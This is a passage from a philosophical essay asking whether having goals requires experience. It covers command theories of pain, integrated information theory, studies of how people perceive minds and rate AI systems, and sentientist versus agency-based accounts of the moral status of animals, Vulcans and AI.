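A man who touches a hot stove moves his hand because it hurts, without looking for a further reason. Some philosophers explain this by treating pain as a kind of command. In 2007 Colin Klein argued that the content of a pain is an imperative, such as an order not to put weight on a sprained ankle. In 2019 Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward proposed that unpleasant experiences have the content "Less of me!" and pleasant ones "More of me!"

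Theories of this kind support a short argument:

1. An experience with valence is, at least in part, a command or motivation to change something or keep it going.
2. A subject who has such a motivation has at least a minimal goal.
3. So nobody can feel pleasure or displeasure without having a goal.

If the premises are true, the dependence is real. A Weather Watcher who enjoyed the sun would have the goal of continuing to enjoy it, even though she could do nothing to achieve it. But the argument shows only that some experience requires goals. It leaves open whether a thermostat could have a goal without feeling anything, and it doesn't cover experiences without valence, such as those of Chalmers's Vulcans.

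A critic can object that commands don't always motivate people. If a stranger shouts "Stop!", a woman may understand him and keep walking. Klein answers that people obey the commands in their pains because they care about their bodies, and he explains pain asymbolia as a loss of this care. But then the motivation comes partly from the care, which was there before the pain.

Painkillers are another difficulty for the view that a headache is only a command to protect the head, since taking an aspirin stops the command without obeying it. Barlassina and Hayward's version handles this case better because the command, "Less of me!", is about the experience itself, and taking an aspirin is a good way to obey it.

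Experiments on rats suggest that pleasure can occur without motivation. In 1989 Kent Berridge and colleagues reported on rats that had lost most of their dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain. The rats wouldn't eat. But when the experimenters put sugar water into their mouths, the rats moved their tongues and mouths the way normal rats do when they taste something sweet. If these movements were signs of pleasure, the rats could enjoy food without being motivated to get it.

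The experiment is some evidence that enjoying food and seeking it depend on different brain processes, but it doesn't refute the command theory. A defender of the theory could say that the rats were still motivated to keep tasting the sugar, or that their movements were reflexes without pleasure.

Someone who rejects the command theory still has to explain why pain and avoidance occur together so reliably. Natural selection could explain this, since an animal whose pain made it lean on a broken leg would be unlikely to leave many descendants. On this view, pain causes the motivation to avoid injury but doesn't contain it. Pain and avoidance would then be strongly correlated, but could occur separately in unusual brains.

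### Strawson on systems without experience

A chess program seems to share a person's ability to play chess. That ability is mental in the person, so the program seems to have a mental ability too. Most people are reluctant to accept this because they think the program has no experience. Strawson considers five responses and finds only two tenable, which he regards as versions of one position. One is that the person and the program share an ability that counts as mental only in the person, and the other is that the program doesn't really play chess.

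Saying that a machine doesn't really do something is more natural in some cases than in others. Strawson imagines two machines that ask and answer personal questions, one "kind" and the other "heartless". He thinks neither is really kind or heartless, because neither is a subject of experience.

Applied to goals, his position gives this argument:

1. Only beings capable of experience have mental properties.
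2. Having a goal is a mental property.
3. So only beings capable of experience have goals.

On one view, goals depend on a general capacity for experience rather than on any particular experience, so a goal itself doesn't have to be felt. For example, a man who intends to go to Paris next week still intends to go while he is in dreamless sleep.

The first premise is true by Strawson's definition of a mental being, so it can't serve as evidence about machines. He admits that people who disagree about the word "mental" can agree on all the facts when they describe them without that word. For example, someone who rejects his definition can say that a chess program aims at checkmate, and someone who accepts it can say that the program only behaves as if it did, but both will predict the same moves.

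Suppose a naturally blindsighted being without any experience sorts circles from squares, using processes as similar as possible to those that support human vision. Under the definition, none of its processes would count as mental, even if the human ones did. Strawson grants that this may not seem satisfactory. A classification based on goals can avoid the problem by describing what the human and the blindsighted being aim at and leaving open whether their aims are "mental".

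### Integrated information theory and agency

Integrated information theory starts from properties that every experience is supposed to have, such as being unified, and infers what a physical system must be like to have experiences. Its measure, Φ (phi), is roughly how much of a system's influence on itself would be lost if we divided it at its weakest point. If two switches each copy the other's last state, cutting either connection removes part of the pair's influence on itself. If only one switch copies the other, influence runs in only one direction, and Φ is zero. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) compares a system whose Φ is near zero to a heap of sand, which is only a collection of parts.

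Das (2023), in *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argues from this theory that nothing can have experience without agency:

1. An experience is identical with a system's irreducible structure of causes and effects within itself.
2. In that structure, past states give rise to future ones.
3. Giving rise to something is purposive, and the structure is the author of whatever happens in it.
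4. So every experience includes the two main features of felt agency, which are a sense of purpose and a sense that one's actions are one's own.

Step 3 is the weak point. A falling domino gives rise to the fall of the next one, but it has no purpose. Das bases this step on David Hume's description of the impression we feel when we "knowingly give rise to" a new movement or perception, but without the word "knowingly", the phrase applies to any cause.

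Leading supporters of the theory describe agency as more demanding. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) breaks down a freely willed action into four experiences: imagining alternatives, considering reasons, deciding, and controlling the action. A woman who is just looking at her bedroom may be doing none of these. The paper also mentions people in states of "pure consciousness", who experience no objects, self or thoughts but still experience something like a vast expanse. It is hard to see what purpose such an experience would have, or how it could include a sense of acting.

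Tononi and colleagues argue that only a conscious being exists for itself, and that only something that exists for itself can will an action. In *What we are is more than what we do*, Albantakis and Tononi (2021) allow that machines without experience could seem to act purposefully, but say that true goals must be meaningful to the agent itself.

This is partly a matter of definition, because "true" goals exclude those that outsiders attribute to a machine. But it also makes a claim that could be wrong, which is that nothing can be meaningful to a system that lacks the right causal structure. If the theory is correct, goals in this stricter sense depend on experience.

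For goals in the ordinary behavioural sense, integrated information theory implies that minds with the same goals can differ in experience. Albantakis compares two of her block-catching creatures, both of which had perfect scores. Signals in one travelled in only one direction, so its Φ was zero. In the other, two hidden elements influenced each other and formed a whole with Φ above zero. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three systems that behave identically and go through equivalent sequences of internal states, but have different causal structures. According to the theory, any experiences they have must also differ.

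*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) acknowledges that examples like these don't settle whether systems that function alike must have the same experience. It proposes testing theories on healthy adult humans, where there is little doubt about what they are experiencing.

The evolved creatures provide some evidence that difficult goals correlate with integrated brains. On the original task, 6 of the 13 perfect strains had feedback connections, so integration gave no clear advantage. In a harder version, the creatures had to catch blocks three or six units wide and avoid blocks four or five units wide. This required more memory, and the creatures evolved more integrated brains. Albantakis explains that a network without feedback could in principle do any task, but integrated networks need fewer elements and connections. An engineer with enough parts could therefore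 build a machine that pursued difficult goals without an integrated brain.

*The integrated information theory of agency* (Desmond and Huneman, 2022) proposes that measures of integration are easier to interpret as measures of agency than of consciousness. It compares agency to a bow tie, with many possible situations on one side, many possible behaviours on the other, and a few goals in the middle that connect them. A hungry dog may find a closed door, an empty bowl or an unguarded sandwich, and it may scratch, whine or steal. The goal of eating explains all three behaviours. Observers can check this pattern without knowing what the dog feels, but anyone who uses Φ, a measure of integration, to measure consciousness must also show that Φ is related to feeling.

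They also call agency and consciousness "duals" in many respects, because an organism acts on its surroundings and undergoes their effects. But the weather acts on a stone, so being acted on isn't enough for feeling. Albantakis's two creatures also pose a problem for using Φ to measure agency. Both connect situations with behaviour well enough to score perfectly, so both should count as agents on the bow-tie account, yet one has a Φ of zero. Another measure of integration might do better. Researchers have many candidate measures of the related idea of autonomy, but Albantakis reports in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* that they haven't agreed on a rigorous definition.

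Das rejects the proposal for a different reason. He says that Desmond and Huneman discuss agency as outsiders observe it, which integrated information theory does not address. But if he is right, his own argument is only about what it feels like to be an agent. Even if every experience included that feeling, a conscious being might still be unable to choose actions based on goals, which is what agency means in a goal-based classification.

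## What each classification implies for moral status

If a machine could pursue goals without feeling anything, people would have to decide whether anyone could wrong it. A being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. On most views a dog has moral status and a cup doesn't, though someone who breaks the cup may wrong its owner. Psychologists have studied which minds people care about for their own sake, and philosophers disagree about which minds people should care about.

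### How people sort minds

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked visitors to a website to compare thirteen characters two at a time. Seven were living humans, including a fetus, a baby, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the visitor. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot, Kismet. Each survey covered all 78 possible pairs with a single question, such as which character was more able to feel pain. Eighteen questions were about mental capacities, and six were about personal judgements, such as which character the visitor liked more. The study collected 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

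The researchers then looked for capacities that rose and fell together from one character to the next. Most of the variation fitted two dimensions:

- Experience covered eleven capacities, including hunger, pain, pleasure, desire and consciousness. It accounted for 88% of the variance.
- Agency covered seven, including self-control, memory, planning and thought. It accounted for 8%.

People thought God had a great deal of agency but little experience. The two dimensions also went with different moral judgements:

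| Judgement | Correlation with experience | Correlation with agency |
|---|---|---|
| Which character would be more painful for you to harm? | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Which would deserve more punishment for causing a death? | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Gray and colleagues concluded that people connect experience with being wronged and agency with being responsible. The evidence is suggestive, but each correlation is based on only thirteen characters. The question meant to measure being wronged asked how painful the harm would be for the person causing it, which isn't the same as how wrong it would be. A man might find it more painful to hurt his own dog than to hurt a stranger.

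The dimensions of experience and agency don't quite match the distinction between experience-based and goal-based classifications. Desire fell under experience, although a goal-based classification sorts minds by what they want. Agency included memory and communication, which a mind could have without choosing actions to reach a goal.

### Body, heart and mind

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argued that this method shows how people compare characters, but not which capacities they think belong together. Each visitor to the website had considered only one capacity. Weisman and her colleagues therefore reversed the procedure and asked each participant to rate one character on 40 capacities. In their first study, 405 people rated either a beetle or a robot. In their fourth, 431 people each rated one of 21 things, from a stapler to an adult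 human. All four studies produced the same three groups of capacities:

- Body: hunger, pain, fear and pleasure, but also free will.
- Heart: embarrassment, pride and guilt, but also self-restraint and telling right from wrong.
- Mind: seeing, hearing and remembering, but also making choices and working towards a goal.

Each group mixes feeling or perceiving with some form of agency. But when the researchers used the earlier method, they again found experience and agency. The two results seem to answer different questions, and both could be correct.

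The number of dimensions also depends on the analysis and on which characters researchers include. *Varieties of experience* (2016) points out that Gray and colleagues reduced their data to a table of 13 characters by 18 capacities, in which they were unlikely to find much more than one dimension. *Expanding the Mind Club* reports three studies of 40 characters, including people, animals and other things, in which a single dimension explained 82–84% of the variance.

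### How people rate AI systems

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things from 0 to 100. Each person saw half of them.

| | Lowest-rated AI system | Highest-rated AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy: 22 | Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy: 39 |
| Experience | Roomba, a vacuum cleaner: 5 | Jennie: 17 |
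| Responsibility for harm | Roomba: 23 | A self-driving Tesla: 55 |
| Capacity to be wronged | Roomba: 18 | Jennie: 36 |

Among the AI systems, Jennie was rated lowest for agency and highest for experience, so people can distinguish the two in machines as well. ChatGPT's rating for experience was not significantly different from a rock's. Across the AI systems, ratings of experience predicted the capacity to be wronged more than twice as strongly as ratings of agency did. But the two predicted responsibility about equally well, which doesn't fit a simple division where experience goes with being wronged and agency with being responsible.

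The Tesla scored about as high as a chimpanzee for responsibility. One of the two questions behind that score was how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person. A car can kill someone, so people may have been thinking about the damage rather than the car's mind.

More recent ratings follow the same pattern. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026), passers-by at fairs, shops and a museum gave AI in general an average of 4.24 out of 7 for agency and 2.31 for experience. After chatting with an AI companion for 15 minutes, they gave that companion an average of 3.92 for agency and 2.29 for experience.

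People also infer sentience from autonomy, and vice versa. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) had participants read about a fictional AI assistant, Corion. Those who read that Corion set its own goals rated its capacity to feel about 30 points higher, out of 100, than those who read that it couldn't act independently. In a second experiment, those who read that Corion had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher than those who read that it had none. Pauketat and colleagues conclude from all their experiments that describing an AI as sentient raises moral concern more than describing it as autonomous, although in the first two the description of autonomy had a slightly larger effect. Since each description changed beliefs about both capacities, it is hard to tell which belief produced the concern.

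*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that some AI system already had subjective experience, and the median member of the public gave 5%. Large majorities of both groups thought an AI system with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions. Far fewer supported giving it civil rights such as voting, and both groups were divided on whether to protect its welfare for its own sake.

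All these studies measure what people attribute to minds, and people can be wrong. Into the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they doubted that babies felt pain as adults do. A survey of those surgeons would have recorded their beliefs, not what the babies felt. Surveys can also show that people tend to think experience is what makes it wrong to harm someone, but they cannot establish that this is true.

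### Sentientism and the Vulcans

Sentientism is the view that moral status depends on sentience, but philosophers use "sentience" in two ways, so Chalmers distinguishes two versions of the view in *Sentience and Moral Status*. Affective sentientism holds that a being has moral status if and only if it can have experiences with valence, such as pleasure and pain. Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer are its best-known defenders. Consciousness sentientism holds that any capacity for experience is enough, and that a being without one has no moral status.

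The two versions have different implications for Vulcans. Chalmers's Vulcans see, think and act consciously, but nothing ever feels good or bad to them. He borrowed the name from *Star Trek*, whose Vulcans do have feelings and learn to control them. A Vulcan in Chalmers's sense can still judge that it is important to advance science and spend her life doing so, without enjoying her successes. No known human is like this. The closest case Chalmers mentions is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who doesn't feel physical pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness, but who has plenty of pleasant experiences.

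Suppose a driver could save an hour by killing a Vulcan. Chalmers thinks this would be monstrous, and about as bad as killing an ordinary human. If he is right, affective sentientism is false.

Chalmers supports this judgement with an argument about people whose pleasures and pains are very faint. If they matter about as much as everyone else, it is hard to see how the tiny difference between faint feelings and none could make a Vulcan not matter at all. If they matter much less, real people with a narrow emotional range matter less than others, which he also finds monstrous.

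An affective sentientist could accept the first option and say that a small difference can cross an important boundary. A woman who can feel even slightly bad has something at stake in what happens to her, and a Vulcan doesn't. Chalmers may need a similar boundary, since he is inclined to give full moral status to a creature with the faintest conscious thought and at most partial status to one with none, though the two differ only slightly.

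The philosopher Declan Smithies defends affective sentientism by arguing that a creature without feelings has no good reasons to act. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear the news and gets no pleasure from turning them on. This disposition doesn't seem to give him a reason to do it. Chalmers replies that a Vulcan is different because she acts on judgements about what is important. His reply depends on whether such judgements can be justified without appeal to feelings. Chalmers thinks they can, and compares them to beliefs about mathematics, which nobody expects feelings to justify.

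Smithies also objects that consciousness sentientism includes too much. He imagines a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. It doesn't care whether the brightness comes or goes, so it is hard to see how anyone could make its life better or worse. Chalmers is unsure about the blob. He is attracted to the view that any consciousness gives a being partial moral status and conscious thought gives it full status, but he doesn't think either claim is obvious.

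Luke Roelofs proposes a position between the two, motivational sentientism, on which moral status requires having conscious states that motivate. It includes the Vulcan because her conscious judgements move her to act, and it excludes the blob. Chalmers worries that it would also exclude a creature that thought about mathematics all day with no motivation, if such a creature is possible.

### Status without experience

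Chalmers tests whether consciousness is necessary for moral status by asking whether a runaway trolley should hit one conscious human or five zombies. He would save the human. He is much less sure about a choice between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies, and says that in practice he would kill the chicken because he might be wrong about zombies.

If each zombie has a one in a thousand chance of mattering as much as a chicken, then by his reasoning a thousand zombies have the same expected importance as one chicken, and a planet of eight billion zombies has the expected importance of eight million chickens. The calculation shows how much a small doubt can count when the numbers are large, but it doesn't show that zombies matter. A similar calculation could favour almost anything that exists in large enough numbers.

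Some philosophers think a being without experience really could have moral status. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini consider language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with a memory and a way of making and revising plans. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. On leading theories of belief and desire, some language agents have both.
2. On leading theories of wellbeing, a life can go better because desires are satisfied, or because it contains goods such as knowledge and achievement.
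3. Wellbeing doesn't require consciousness.
4. So some language agents can be better or worse off.

The third step is the most controversial. Chalmers grants that theories based on desires or achievements don't easily explain why wellbeing would require consciousness, since people can have unconscious desires. His explanation, which he calls speculative, is that things can be meaningful only to a conscious being. On this view, a Vulcan's desire to advance science matters because she is conscious, while the same desire in a zombie may not matter.

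A critic could ask what consciousness contributes. Suppose engineers gave an unconscious machine a single experience of brightness, unconnected with anything it was trying to do. It would be odd if its goals then began to matter. Chalmers could answer that conscious thought about the goals makes the difference, and he does think conscious thought and action explain why Vulcans matter. But this is a judgement about cases, and someone who doesn't share it will want a further reason.

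The desire-based view has its own difficulty with simple machines. If learning and pursuing a goal were enough, Michie's matchboxes would have moral status, and throwing them away might wrong them. Defenders can also require beliefs, long-term plans or the ability to reflect on one's goals, but then they have to explain why these matter when simpler forms of goal pursuit don't.

François Kammerer argues from the philosophy of mind that if materialism is true, experience is probably not the kind of thing that could have the special moral importance people give it. According to a forum summary of his argument, *Ethics without sentience*, he calls sentience a "black box" and compares it to the will of God, because people rely on it to settle moral questions without knowing what it is or how it settles them. This is a good reason to be suspicious of confident appeals to sentience, but it is weaker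 evidence that sentience doesn't matter, since people had strong reasons to avoid causing pain long before they knew anything about nerves.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others, describes consciousness and robust agency as two possible routes to moral status for an AI system, without choosing between them. Each route depends on a moral claim, that the property is enough for moral status, and a factual claim, that the system has the property.

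Suppose someone is 90% sure that consciousness is enough for moral status and thinks a certain system has a 10% chance of being conscious. The first route then gives the system a 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% chance of moral status. If she thinks there is only a 20% chance that robust agency is enough, but a 50% chance that the system has it, the second route gives 10%. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

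1 − (0.91 × 0.90) = 18.1%

So a moral view she thinks is probably false doubles the system's chance of mattering morally. But consciousness and robust agency may not be independent routes to moral status, since some of the same features could produce both.

### Three minds and six views

To compare the views, take three imaginary minds:

- A Vulcan scientist has conscious thoughts and long-term projects but no pleasure or pain.
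- A machine makes long-term plans and revises its own goals after reflection, but has no experience.
- A small sea creature feels pain when something injures it and pulls away, but it can't plan or reflect.

| View | Vulcan | Machine | Sea creature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective sentientism | No | No | Yes |
| Consciousness sentientism | Yes | No | Yes |
| Motivational sentientism | Yes | No | Yes, if its pain motivates it |
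| Desires are enough | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it wants the pain to stop |
| Moral status requires robust agency | Yes | Yes | No |
| Either consciousness or robust agency is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for the Vulcan assume, as Chalmers holds, that she has desires without feelings. If desires require feelings, as Smithies holds, she has no desires, and she would lack moral status on the desire-based view unless that view defined desire without reference to feelings.

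Classifying minds by whether they have any experience groups the Vulcan with the sea creature, while classifying them by whether they plan groups her with the machine. Neither classification groups the machine with the sea creature, so anyone who thinks both of them matter must use more than one criterion. Affective sentientism holds that only the sea creature matters, so it needs a narrower classification by experience, based on whether that experience has valence. Worley's classes leave out valence and would rank the Vulcan far above the sea creature.

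The views also differ on what counts as harm. Operating on the sea creature without an anaesthetic would hurt it. The same operation would cause the Vulcan no suffering, but if she has moral status, someone could wrong her by destroying her research or killing her. If the machine matters, the obvious way to harm it is to stop it from achieving its goals. So two people who agree that a mind has moral status may disagree about what they owe it.

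Chalmers expects the dispute about valence to make little difference for animals, because feelings probably evolved early and most conscious animals are likely to have them. He thinks it could matter more for AI. Researchers have established ways to build something like perception and thought into a machine, but no agreed way to build in feelings, so the first conscious AI systems might be like Vulcans. People could use such systems as tools without wronging them if affective sentientism is true, but could be doing enormous harm if it is false.

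### Whether a wider range of experience should count for more

Even if a woman and a hen both have moral status, they may not have equal moral weight, which is how much their interests count. A woman can probably have many kinds of experience that a hen can't. The "range" of a mind's experience can mean the number of kinds it can have, as in the set E(x), or the distance between its best and worst experiences. The two can differ, since a bat's echolocation may add a kind of experience without making any of its pains worse.

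One argument for giving more moral weight to minds with a wider range of experience is that they can be harmed in more ways. A woman who faces a painful operation may dread it for weeks, worry about her children and feel humiliated by her dependence on nurses. A hen can't suffer in all these ways. The woman may also lose more by dying, since she has plans for years ahead. John Stuart Mill argued that some pleasures are better in kind, and thought it better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig. He relied on the judgment of people who knew both kinds of pleasure, but no human has experienced a pig's pleasures as a pig does.

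Suppose a woman's experiences range from −100 at worst to +100 at best, and a hen's from −20 to +20. Moving the woman from her worst state to her best is a gain of 200, and doing the same for the hen is a gain of 40. Helping six hens this way would do more good than helping the woman, because their total gain would be 240. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable way to measure the real ones across species.

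The main argument against extra weight is that a pain of a given intensity seems equally bad whoever feels it. Singer holds that similar interests deserve equal consideration. If the woman and the hen both have a pain at −10, the woman's ability to enjoy opera doesn't make her pain worse. Comparisons between humans support this. A colour-blind man has fewer colour experiences than his sister, and a woman with aphantasia can't picture her friends' faces at will, but hardly anyone thinks their toothaches matter less.

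A narrower range of experiences might make some suffering worse. A man can tell himself that the dentist will finish in five minutes, whereas a dog at the vet may have no idea that the pain will end. Richard Dawkins has suggested that less intelligent animals might need stronger pain to learn what to avoid. This is speculation, but it shows that we can't infer how intense an animal's pain is from how many other experiences it can have.

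Weighing minds by how many kinds of experience they have also raises the problem of ranking them. As in the invented example of the scrub jay and the rat, the order could depend on how much weight each of Birch and colleagues' dimensions gets, but changing those weights shouldn't make a rat's life less important.

Most of these arguments are compatible if the range of a mind's experience affects what can benefit or harm it, but not how much those benefits and harms count. Closing an art gallery may be a greater loss to the sister than to her colour-blind brother, but an equally painful burn is equally bad for both. The same principle explains why dread makes the woman's operation worse for her without making her toothache matter more than the hen's equally intense pain.

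Killing is harder to fit into this account. If how bad a death is depends only on what the mind loses, killing a person with few pleasures ahead of her would be less serious than killing someone with many. Most people reject this for humans but accept something like it when they compare a human with a hen. They could hold that every mind above some threshold, such as the capacity for conscious thought, has an equal claim not to be killed. But a threshold high enough to exclude all hens might also exclude some humans with severe brain damage, and a lower one might include many more animals than people now protect.
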